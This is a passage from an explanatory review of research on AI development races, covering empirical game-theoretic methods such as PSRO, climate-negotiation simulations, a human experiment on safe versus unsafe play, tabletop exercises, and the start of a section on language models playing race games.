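Hidden information makes the game harder to solve, because a company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models has to act on beliefs about them, while the rivals act on beliefs about it. Over a long period, choices also interact in ways that no short formula captures. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) describes the same limit in climate policy. A simple repeated game shows why countries leave emissions cuts to others,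 but it becomes too complex to solve once commitments build up over time, countries choose several things at once, and emissions affect temperatures with a delay.

Long-established algorithms can find an equilibrium of a game, but only if someone can write down its payoff table. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the main method in this area, add that a single equilibrium is informative when two players' interests are exactly opposed, because it gives the payoff each player can guarantee. In AI races, both sides can gain from restraint, so one equilibrium may be far better than another, and finding just one is less informative.

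### Markov games and moving targets

The usual framework for learning in a race is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the definition that Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, use, it has five parts:

- a set of players;
- a set of states;
- the actions open to each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and combination of actions;
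- a payoff for each player, which depends on the state, the actions and the state that follows.

In the example race, the transition rule updates both companies' steps and determines at random whether the race continues. Because a setback can wipe out everything a company has earned, it is simplest to give all rewards at the end. A learning program then receives a single reward after about nine moves, with no indication of which moves produced it.

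Under independent learning, each player runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm and treats the other players as part of the environment. This is easy to set up, but the environment changes as the others learn. Suppose two companies learn to play a nine-round race at 60 percent maximum risk. A company that plays one Unsafe round earns 103.0 if its rival always plays Safe, 56.0 if the rival also plays one Unsafe round, and 9.6 if the rival plays two. If the company first learns against a rival that always plays Safe, its estimate is correct at the time but becomes useless as the rival learns. Independent learners may therefore never settle on stable strategies.

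Self-play trains a strategy against itself. It needs only one learner, but a program that keeps only its newest strategy can cycle through the same strategies repeatedly. At 90 percent risk in the same race, for example, the best response to seven Unsafe rounds is eight, and the best response to eight is seven. Bighashdel and colleagues recount that researchers who evolved competing populations of programs had a similar problem when a population lost a trait that had stopped being useful and then needed it again. The researchers solved this by keeping an archive of old strategies, and an empirical game works in much the same way.

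### Building an empirical game

A researcher who wants to analyse a race in this way proceeds as follows:

1. Write a simulator, a program that takes one strategy per player, plays out the race and returns the payoffs.
2. Choose a small set of strategies for each player.
3. Run every combination of these strategies many times and enter the average payoffs in a table.
4. Solve the table, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium.
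5. Look for strategies outside the table that would have earned more against the solution.

The third step can miss an equilibrium if it uses too few runs. At 90 percent risk, the Unsafe equilibrium depends on a small difference in payoffs. Mutual Unsafe play yields an average of 6.8, from a one-in-ten chance of 68, while playing Safe yields a certain 5.4. With 100 simulated races, there is about a 21 percent chance that the estimate for mutual Unsafe play falls below 5.4, which removes the Unsafe equilibrium from the table. With the 10,000 races per pairing that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, the chance is negligible.

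Simulations are often too slow to repeat that many times. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) replaces the table with a game tree, whose branches are moves and chance events, to extract more information from each run. A researcher can then pool all the runs that reached the same chance event, whereas a table treats every combination of strategies separately. Konicki and colleagues prove that with high probability the tree gives more accurate payoffs than a table made from the same data, and they found the same in experiments on three small games.

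The fifth step measures regret, which is how much more a player could have earned by switching to its best response while the others kept their strategies. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. In the two-strategy table for the example race at 60 percent risk, both companies always playing Safe is an equilibrium, because the only alternative is Always Unsafe. If a company may also play one Unsafe round out of nine, it can earn 103.0 instead of 59, so its regret is 44.0.

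In a large game nobody can calculate the exact best response, so researchers train an approximate one and use its payoff to estimate regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategies. This estimate is only a lower bound, because training may have missed a better response. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a solution to which no better response could be found with the available computing power. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, warn against comparing regrets from separate runs, because each run tests a different set of alternatives. They measure every solution against the same extra set of strategies, which they train separately.

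The fourth step can use a solution other than a Nash equilibrium. Koliou and Vouros use α-Rank, which applies the finite-population process of imitation and mutation to the strategies in an empirical game and ranks combinations of strategies by the share of time the process spends at each in the long run. It suits players who formed their habits separately, which probably describes AI companies better than joint training does. Koliou and Vouros tested it on a cooperative graph-colouring puzzle, so its value for modelling races is still uncertain.

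### PSRO line by line

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, automate the choice of strategies. The policy space is the set of all possible strategies, and a response oracle is any procedure that returns a good response to given opponents. In practice this is usually deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the strategy. Following the pseudocode in Smith and colleagues, the method works like this:

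1. Give each player one or more starting strategies.
2. Simulate every combination and put the average payoffs in a table.
3. Start with a mixture that gives each starting strategy equal probability.
4. For each player, train a new strategy over many practice games. Before each game, draw the opponent's strategy at random from the current mixture.
5. Add the new strategy to the player's set.
6. Simulate the combinations that the table doesn't yet contain.
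7. Solve the enlarged table to get a new mixture, and return to step 4.
8. When a stopping rule applies, report the latest mixture.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so each learner has a stationary target. The opponents change only between rounds of training, and the table keeps the old strategies.

The procedure in step 7, the meta-strategy solver, determines which opponents the next strategy trains against. If it returns a Nash equilibrium, PSRO becomes a version of the older double oracle algorithm. In a finite game, this will eventually reach an equilibrium of the whole game if training finds an improvement whenever one exists. If the solver gives every strategy in the table equal weight, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play.

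An equilibrium of an incomplete payoff table can be a poor opponent to train against, because it omits strategies that matter in the full game. Bighashdel and colleagues call this overfitting. One remedy in the original 2017 work is a solver based on the replicator equation that keeps every strategy's share at or above a minimum, so that new strategies are also trained against opponents outside the equilibrium.

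Researchers commonly either fix the number of iterations in advance or stop when the estimated regret falls below a threshold. A fixed number is easier to plan for, but it does not show whether the resulting strategies are good.

### PSRO on a nine-round race

The example race becomes simple enough to work through by hand if it always lasts nine rounds and each company decides in advance how many of them to play Unsafe. Each company then has ten strategies, from zero to nine Unsafe rounds. If a company chooses *a* Unsafe rounds and its rival chooses *b*, its round payoffs add up to 9 + 1.4*a* − 0.4*b*. The company with more Unsafe rounds wins, and they tie if the numbers are equal. The prize and the setback work as before, so a company that wins or ties faces a setback risk of *a*/9 times the maximum.

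Start both companies at Always Safe with a maximum risk of 60 percent, and let the solver return a Nash equilibrium. Against a rival with no Unsafe rounds, playing one is enough to win. It brings in 110.4 with a setback risk of 6.7 percent, which is worth 103.0. Two Unsafe rounds would earn only 96.9, since they add risk to a race the company has already won. PSRO therefore adds "one Unsafe round" to the table. In the enlarged table this strategy is dominant, both companies adopt it, and each now earns 56.0. The best response to one Unsafe round is two, and so on:

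| Unsafe rounds each in the current solution | Payoff to each | Best response | Payoff of best response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0 | 1 | 103.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 2 | 96.5 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 3 | 89.9 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 46.2 | 5 | 76.3 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 39.0 | 7 | 62.1 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 31.3 | 9 | 47.4 | 16.1 |
| 9 | 27.2 | 9 | 27.2 | 0 |

Each new strategy uses one more Unsafe round, until both companies play nine Unsafe rounds, earn 27.2 and cannot gain by switching. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but together the steps reduce each company's payoff by more than half. A researcher who stopped after four iterations would report a moderate race with four Unsafe rounds each, and only the regret of 30.1 would show that the process had not yet converged.

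The starting strategies and the solver both affect how long this takes. If the table begins with Always Safe and Always Unsafe, it has two pure equilibria. A solver that picks the Unsafe one finishes immediately, because nine Unsafe rounds is already the best response to nine. A solver that always picks the safer equilibrium adds strategies with one, two, three and then four Unsafe rounds. Once both players choose four, the safer equilibrium is no longer stable, because switching to Always Unsafe earns 48.0, compared with 46.2 for staying, and the process moves to nine. A solver that weights all strategies equally gets stuck on the run that starts from Always Safe, because the best response to an even mixture of zero to five Unsafe rounds is five, which the table already contains.

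At 10 percent risk, the first best response to Always Safe is to play six Unsafe rounds, because the extra round payoffs outweigh the extra risk up to that point. The next best responses are seven, eight and nine Unsafe rounds, and the race ends with both companies always playing Unsafe and earning 61.2.

At 90 percent, the companies again add Unsafe rounds one at a time, but they stop before the maximum. When both play seven, each earns 19.8, and a company that alone switched to eight would earn 23.5. If both played eight, each would earn 13.4. A company that then returned to seven would lose the race but earn 15.6 with no risk of a setback, which only a winner can suffer. In the only pure equilibria, therefore, one company plays eight and earns 23.5 while the other plays seven and earns 15.6. In a mixed equilibrium, each company plays seven with probability 37 percent and eight otherwise,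 earning 17.2 on average. Self-play would alternate between seven and eight, while PSRO has both in its table and can find any of these equilibria without training a strategy with nine.

In the nine-round version, each company fixes its number of Unsafe rounds in advance, so it can't react to its rival. The result is poor partly for this reason, since reacting can restore restraint. Two companies that start Safe and copy each other, as in the equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han found at 90 percent risk, earn 59 each, far more than either earns when one plays eight Unsafe rounds and the other seven.

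### What the search costs

The 60 percent run that starts from Always Safe is a worst case for double oracle, because the table ends up containing every strategy in the game. A full table is manageable with ten strategies, but not when the number of strategies has 154 digits. Bighashdel and colleagues also cite a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many iterations in games with hidden information. In practice, researchers hope that a small part of the game is enough, and sometimes it is. Methods inspired by PSRO reached top performance in a simplified version of the board game Stratego and beat expert players at the video game StarCraft.

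Each iteration also needs a new round of deep reinforcement learning for every player. Smith and colleagues point out that much of this training repeats earlier work, since the current mixture usually contains opponents from previous rounds. One of their two PSRO variants trains only against the newest opponent and combines the result with what the program learned about the older ones. The other blends several opponents into one before training. Both variants needed substantially less simulation than ordinary PSRO and reached equally good or better solutions in a small poker game and a game about harvesting apples that grow back more slowly when players take too many.

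The table grows quickly with the number of companies. With ten strategies each, two companies have 100 possible combinations and five have 100,000. If the five companies are interchangeable, only 2,002 of those combinations are distinct, but the players in a race between one leader, two followers and two governments are not all interchangeable.

Small technical choices can also change the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that other researchers listed 37 implementation details needed to reproduce one popular algorithm's results on video games. The survey recommends at least ten runs with different random starting points for every setting, which takes a lot of computation when each run contains many rounds of training.

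### Races with hidden information

A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. When companies can't observe everything, ruling out such threats requires specifying what each company believes as well as what it does.

Suppose a rival delays a release. It may be testing more carefully, or it may be keeping a stronger model secret. The company watching can't tell these situations apart, and game theorists put them in the same information set. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium assigns a probability to each situation in every information set and requires three things:

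- Each player's strategy is the best available at every information set, given its beliefs there.
- Beliefs follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, wherever play actually leads.
- In situations that the strategies never produce, beliefs must still fit a single ranking of which histories are more plausible.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) gives a practical algorithm for finding these equilibria in two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker that goes through the game many times and shifts each decision towards actions that would have done better. The new version also updates the players' beliefs after every pass. Konicki and colleagues prove that it converges when the players' interests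 are exactly opposed. For other games they have only experiments, in which the most a player could gain by acting differently at any single decision was about 0.01, with payoffs in the tens.

Konicki and colleagues then used the algorithm as the meta-strategy solver in a version of PSRO that stores a game tree instead of a table. In a generalised card game, the new solver mostly led to lower regret than an ordinary Nash equilibrium did. In a bargaining game with private valuations, neither approach was clearly better. They suggest this is because most of the uncertainty in the bargaining game disappears early, once a player reveals a signal about its outside offer, which leaves little to form beliefs about.

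By that reasoning, an AI race with lasting secrecy should look more like the card game. But the algorithm handles only two players, and it needs a tree of who can observe what, which modellers would have to guess for AI companies.

### Countries that learn to negotiate

Few, if any, published studies seem to use PSRO or similar training to find strategies for an AI race. The Q-learning model of users and developers by Bashir and colleagues comes close, but its players choose from a fixed list. Pham and colleagues tested language models that had not been trained on the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing games. In most of these games, states raced indirectly, through companies.

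The closest work on states is about climate change, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but everyone shares the benefit. Economists have long used the RICE model, which divides the world into regions that invest, produce and emit. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) treats RICE as a game and solves it without learning. Each region in turn computes its best response to the others' plans, and in numerical tests this process converges to an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every region fixes its whole schedule in advance, like the companies in the nine-round race.

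*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, which adds negotiation and trains the regions by reinforcement learning. The model has 27 regions and covers a century in five-year steps. At each step, a region sets its savings, emission cuts, tariffs, imports and exports. In the basic negotiation protocol, regions make offers to one another in pairs, and each is then bound by the most ambitious proposal it has accepted. A later version of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares this protocol with a climate club inspired by carbon border tariffs. Both reduce warming significantly compared with no negotiation, but they also slightly reduce production.

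Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, analysed the first version of the simulator while competing in a contest based on it, and found that much of the apparent cooperation was not learned. The simulator enforces agreements by removing forbidden actions from a region's options. Each region sends and receives a total of 54 proposals, so at least one ambitious proposal is likely to be accepted by chance. If regions proposed each of ten levels equally often and accepted half of all proposals at random, a region would have about a 94 percent chance of being bound to the highest level. The protocol performed better after one practice game than after extensive training.

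They also tested whether regions could punish one another by comparing regions that faced heavy tariffs from everyone with regions that faced none. Across 1,000 simulations per condition, the rewards did not differ significantly. This was because an accounting error made a tariff reduce the consumption of the region that imposed it but not that of its target. Cutting off trade even made regions better off. The regions therefore had no leverage in negotiations, whatever they learned. Two of the critics, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, later joined the team behind the 2025 version.

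Moll-Elsborg and colleagues take a different approach to enforcement, in which a country can break its word but pays for it. Their model has four identical countries and runs from 2016 to 2085. Each year has three stages:

1. Every country makes each of the others an offer, consisting of a promise about its own methane cuts and a request for the other's. Both can be none, half or full effort.
2. Countries accept or reject the offers they have received.
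3. Each country chooses its actual effort on energy, methane and land use, and how much to invest in protection against climate damage. If its methane cuts fall short of its highest accepted commitment, it pays a penalty.

Climate damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so each additional tenth of a degree does more damage than the one before. Each country has its own neural network and learns to maximise its own reward, which is always negative because it consists of damage and costs. The baseline is a fixed policy in which all four countries make the same effort. A country that does less than this gains slightly, improving its own reward from −21.78 to −21.69, but the total for all four falls from −87.12 to −87.32.

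These are the results for medium climate damage, as ranges over three training runs:

| Penalty | Total reward, before penalties | Peak warming | Highest average commitment accepted by any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | Not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.32 |
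| Fixed equal effort | −87.1 | 1.51°C | None made |

Without penalties, the countries did worse than under equal effort, and some did far more of the work than others. A low penalty improved the results even though countries broke 5 to 15 of their 69 commitments, and a medium penalty ended the violations. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious promises. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation.

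The evidence for the second half of that trade-off is weaker. Peak warming was about the same under all three penalties, and at least one run with the high penalty did nearly as well as the others. With only three runs, the poor ones could be training failures. The evidence that some penalty helps is stronger, because the range of results with no penalty doesn't overlap with the ranges for a low or medium one.

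For AI agreements, the study is useful mainly as a template. Researchers could build a similar simulator in which companies offer each other testing periods or limits on computing power, then vary the fine for breaking these agreements. The study's numerical results would not apply to AI, because countries gain nothing from being the first to emit, whereas AI companies may gain from being the first to develop a system. The model also applies penalties automatically, without anyone having to detect violations or agree to punish them. Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023), in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, point out that at least a majority of players must accept the rules of negotiation before negotiations can start.

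### Strategies that nobody trained

PSRO can only evaluate strategies that it has found, and a more profitable strategy may be missing from the table. In the restrained equilibrium at 90 percent risk, for example, both companies start Safe and copy each other. A company could instead play Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth until the race ends. Its rival would copy every move one round late and always finish half a step behind. Averaged over the possible lengths of the race, the defector would earn about 64, compared with 59 for continuing to copy.

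The rival cannot prevent this, because nobody can catch a company that is ahead and keeps playing Unsafe. Mutual copying is therefore an equilibrium of the four-strategy table but not of the race itself. A single round of training against the copying strategy might well have found the profitable deviation that the table omits. Any restraint that an empirical game appears to support could fail in the same way, because the game may omit a strategy that defeats it. A finding that restraint fails is also provisional, because the missing strategy could be one that deters unsafe play.

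Trained strategies are also unreliable in situations that training rarely reached. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes an experiment in which two methods estimated the value of investment decisions from data covering 11 of 4,795 possible cases. One method fitted the data about 1,500 times more closely than the other, yet their average errors over all the cases were nearly the same. In a simulated AI race, training could rarely reach the breakdown of a long-standing agreement, and low training error would then be no evidence that the companies' reactions to it were sensible.

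### Errors in the simulator

Every payoff in an empirical game comes from the simulator, so more training can't correct a mistake in the simulator's rules. It may make the results worse, because a learning program will exploit a faulty rule as readily as a realistic one. Renting and colleagues deliberately exploited such a fault. Some of their contest entries were practically untrained and relied on the way RICE-N enforced agreements.

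A common problem with simulations is that agents have no reason to account for harm that comes after the end. RICE-N's regions faced no consequences after the final year, and by then unchecked warming had reduced their output by only about 8.5 percent. Renting and colleagues extended the simulation to 200 and 300 years, which raised the damage to about 13 and 22 percent, but the regions still did not learn to cut emissions more. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues add 15 further years of expected damage to the final reward to account for later harm. A simulated AI race that stops when the first company reaches its goal would have the same flaw if most of the harm came afterwards.

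Another risk is that researchers often replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation, which may be inaccurate. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a climate model. This made training the agents more than 100 times faster, with a typical temperature error of 0.0004°C. They could measure that error because they had a detailed climate model to compare with, but nobody has a comparable model of how safety shortcuts lead to AI accidents.

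Even one doubtful rule can change the kind of equilibrium a model produces. In the nine-round race at 90 percent risk, the company that plays seven Unsafe rounds accepts losing because second place carries no risk. Suppose instead that a losing company also faces a risk of a setback, in proportion to its Unsafe rounds, and can lose its round payoffs. Dropping from eight Unsafe rounds to seven then earns 4.7 instead of 15.6, which is less than the 13.4 from staying level. The unequal equilibrium disappears, and in the only pure equilibria both companies play eight Unsafe rounds or both play nine. The published rule exposes one company in the pair to a setback, while the altered rule exposes both, each with a probability of at least 80 percent.

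## How people play an AI race game

Simulations can show which strategies succeed in a race, but only an experiment with human players can show whether people use them. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore paid participants to play the example race.

### The participants and the plan

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time before the race or failed a comprehension test five times. The average age was 28, and 44 percent of those analysed came from South Africa. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of 2p per point, so the 100-point prize was worth £2. Two people who always played Safe would each earn about £1.18 from the race.

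The software matched participants at random, and each pair played one race. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI. After each round, participants saw both players' moves and the earnings, progress and risk so far.

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe, especially at 90 percent. They added the 10 percent version after early results led them to revise their model.

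The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. It leaves out the first round, in which nobody had a previous move to react to.

### What the planned tests found

The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The rates were almost identical even though a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 percent chance of a setback in the lower-risk version and a 51 percent chance in the higher-risk one. The spread of the results makes it unlikely that the higher risk truly reduced Unsafe play by ten percentage points or more.

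The equilibrium calculations for the four strategies Fernández Domingos and Han compared had predicted constant Unsafe play at 60 percent and none at 90 percent.

Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, as a measure of their attitude to risk. Their choice did not significantly predict Unsafe play. If anything, people who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less. A single choice is a crude measure, but the result fits a survey of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, in which attitudes to risk were also weak predictors.

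At 10 percent maximum risk, participants played Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. One figure caption in the paper reverses this, but the table of averages is clear. The difference from each of the other versions is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant once the analysis accounts for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three versions on different dates instead of assigning people to them at random. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so differences in who took part may partly explain the gap.

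### What people seemed to react to

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe move, meaning the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b. With all four factors included together, the estimates are:

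| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe last round | 0.832 | 2.3 | p < 0.001 |
| Participant played Unsafe in round one | 0.207 | 1.2 | p < 0.1 |
| Participant played Unsafe last round | 0.007 | 1.0 | Not significant |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 | 1.1 | Not significant |

The rival's last move has a clear effect. A participant with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 70 percent chance after the rival played Unsafe. The first-round effect is less certain, because it is significant at the 5 percent level only when the regression leaves out the last moves and the lead.

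Being ahead or behind makes no clear difference in this table, which is surprising for a paper called *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. The effect appears when the regression allows the influence of a lead to depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from that version gives:

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in odds of Unsafe |
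|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. After a round in which both players chose Safe, people who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than people who were ahead, but this result is only just significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression omits the first move (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders more likely to play Unsafe again.

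Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game could produce it without any fear. Because losers can't suffer a setback, a participant who expects to lose gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe round at no risk. Someone sure to win a nine-round race at 60 percent maximum risk gains the same 1.4 points from an extra Unsafe round but loses about 7 in expectation. A version in which losers could also suffer setbacks would help separate the two explanations.

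### Does one player's move cause the other's?

The strong link between a rival's Unsafe move and a participant's next move looks like retaliation or an attempt to keep up, but it is weaker in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered to test risk attitudes. That regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Its coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.282, compared with 0.640 in the closest exploratory version, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). In the same regression, people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again.

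Random matching rules out the possibility that similar people ended up together, but influence can also run from the participant to the rival. If a participant plays Unsafe most of the time whatever happens, and the rival responds in kind, the rival's Unsafe moves will help to predict the participant's next move even though the participant isn't reacting to anything. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects. Choices in round two would give a cleaner test, because the rival's first move can't be a response to anything the participant did.

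The experiment also can't show that competition causes Unsafe play, since every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy reduce competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure. A comparison group that developed its technology without a rival would test the recommendation more directly.

Together, these factors explain little of what people did. The regression's pseudo R², a measure of fit, is about 0.04, whereas values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate an excellent fit for this kind of model.

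### The four-strategy model

Fernández Domingos and Han then asked whether a few simple strategies could reproduce the averages. They ran the finite-population process of imitation and mutation with the four strategies from their equilibrium analysis: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe (start Safe, then copy the rival's last move) and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (start Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move).

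They first assumed strong selection, with β at 2, so that players copy a strategy earning just one point more 88 percent of the time. The most common strategy then depends on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy | Why it does well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | Speed is worth more than the small risk |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | It beats an Always Safe rival with a single Unsafe round |
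| 90% | Conditionally Safe | It stays just behind an Unsafe rival and so avoids the setback |

With selection this strong, Unsafe play is very common until the maximum risk passes about 60 percent and then drops almost to zero. Real participants did not behave this way. The model fits their behaviour best when β is 0.01, a value at which payoffs barely affect copying. Fernández Domingos and Han set the mutation rate at 5 percent to allow for noisy behaviour. With these settings, all four strategies remain in use and the differences between risk levels are small.

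This fit comes more from noise than from the four strategies. If all four were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe at every risk level, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. Participants' averages ranged from 56 to 64 percent, so a model with very weak selection, which keeps the strategies almost equally common, already predicts values close to theirs. The model also has to match only three numbers, one for each risk level. Better evidence for the revised model is that it led Fernández Domingos and Han to expect a clearer difference at low risk before they ran the 10 percent version.

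"Noise" here covers everything the model leaves out. Some people may have misunderstood the payoffs or cared little about a few pence, while others may have followed a sensible rule that isn't on the list, such as playing Unsafe only when more than one step behind. The low β also doesn't measure how quickly people learn. Each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could imitate a more successful strategy. Experienced players might follow the payoffs much more closely.

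### Intelligence Rising

Participants in the experiment had only two moves, while players of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising can attempt almost anything. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports what the game's three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, in secret if it wishes. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

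Most games had 8 to 12 players, who knew far more about AI than the general population. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They were also a fairly uniform group, because the facilitators found them mainly by word of mouth among people already interested in AI risk. Several patterns kept recurring:

- Companies stressed the importance of safety to governments but left their own safety work until late in the game.
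- Teams stole one another's research, and those that fell behind often attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually broke it.
- No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

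Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better.

The refusal to delay is striking because so many players knew and cared about AI safety. It could reflect competitive pressure or simply a wish to see how the story ended. Teams often faced this choice on the final turn, when waiting could bring no later reward, and a disaster in a game harms nobody.

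Other patterns come partly from the game's design. The facilitators had built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and governments did struggle to keep up. After an agreement, the facilitator sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, which may have led players to consider defecting.

The Intelligence Rising games were not controlled experiments, which change one thing and keep the rest the same. To find out whether inspections prevent cheating, for example, researchers would need to compare many similar games with and without them. The evidence also relies heavily on memory, since the facilitators had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators acknowledge that they designed the game, ruled on players' actions and interpreted the results themselves.

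Intelligence Rising is useful for finding moves that formal models omit, such as theft, nationalisation and attacks by the side that is losing. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be more likely to attack to protect an AI monopoly than to prevent one. Runners-up often attacked in the game, which is a reason to examine attacks meant to prevent a monopoly as well, but it is not evidence of how often real states would attack.

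### From participants to boards and governments

An online participant decides alone, within two minutes, with about £2 at stake, while a company's board or a government can take months, consult experts and lose far more. The experiment's relevance to boards and governments depends on how differently leaders and groups behave from ordinary individuals.

Some evidence suggests that leaders aren't very different from ordinary citizens. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the results of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that this result survived many robustness tests, but that only 28 of the experimental treatments had a significant effect on citizens and only 30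 had one on elites. The two groups may look alike mainly because most treatments affected neither.

The race experiment has a similar weakness. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not change participants' behaviour, but their potential losses were small. A board that could lose the whole company might respond differently.

Working in a group doesn't seem to remove the biases most relevant to a race. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on foreign policy decisions, in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases, including taking more risks when facing losses. Neither giving the group a hierarchy nor letting its members decide as equals made a significant difference. If individuals in an AI race gamble to catch up, committees may well do so too.

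Groups of strangers still lack the experience of a cabinet or a board. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) argues that the balance of experience between leaders and their advisers affects decisions in war, and that experience can have good and bad psychological effects. Real decision-makers could therefore be more or less cautious than the participants.

Professional experience can change which incentives matter. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk both when they competed for a prize and when they only saw a ranking, whereas only the prize affected students. The example race has a prize, so professionals might react to falling behind at least as strongly as ordinary participants do. AI companies also compete in public rankings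 of their models, and an experiment with ordinary participants could underestimate the pressure these rankings create.

These studies make it plausible that companies and governments also take more risks when they fall behind. But how often people play Unsafe depends on the stakes and the rules, so the studies are no reason to expect the same rate outside the game.

Testing real decision-makers is possible but difficult. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members facing a simulated emergency involving AI. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 officials, so together they would have formed at most 30 pairs if they had played the example race, compared with 172 pairs in the experiment.

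## Language models playing companies and states

Senior officials are hard to recruit as players, but a language model can play the same game thousands of times at little cost. The results are hard to interpret because a model's moves depend on the strategic situation but also on the wording of its instructions and how its developer trained it.

### How a simulation works

The model supplies only the moves, and ordinary software does the rest. In the version of the example race that Pham and colleagues built, each round goes as follows:

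1. The software sends each model a prompt, a written instruction that gives it the role of a company and states the round, the maximum risk, every company's progress and their last moves.
2. Each model replies with a move. The software hides all replies until every company has answered, so the moves are simultaneous.
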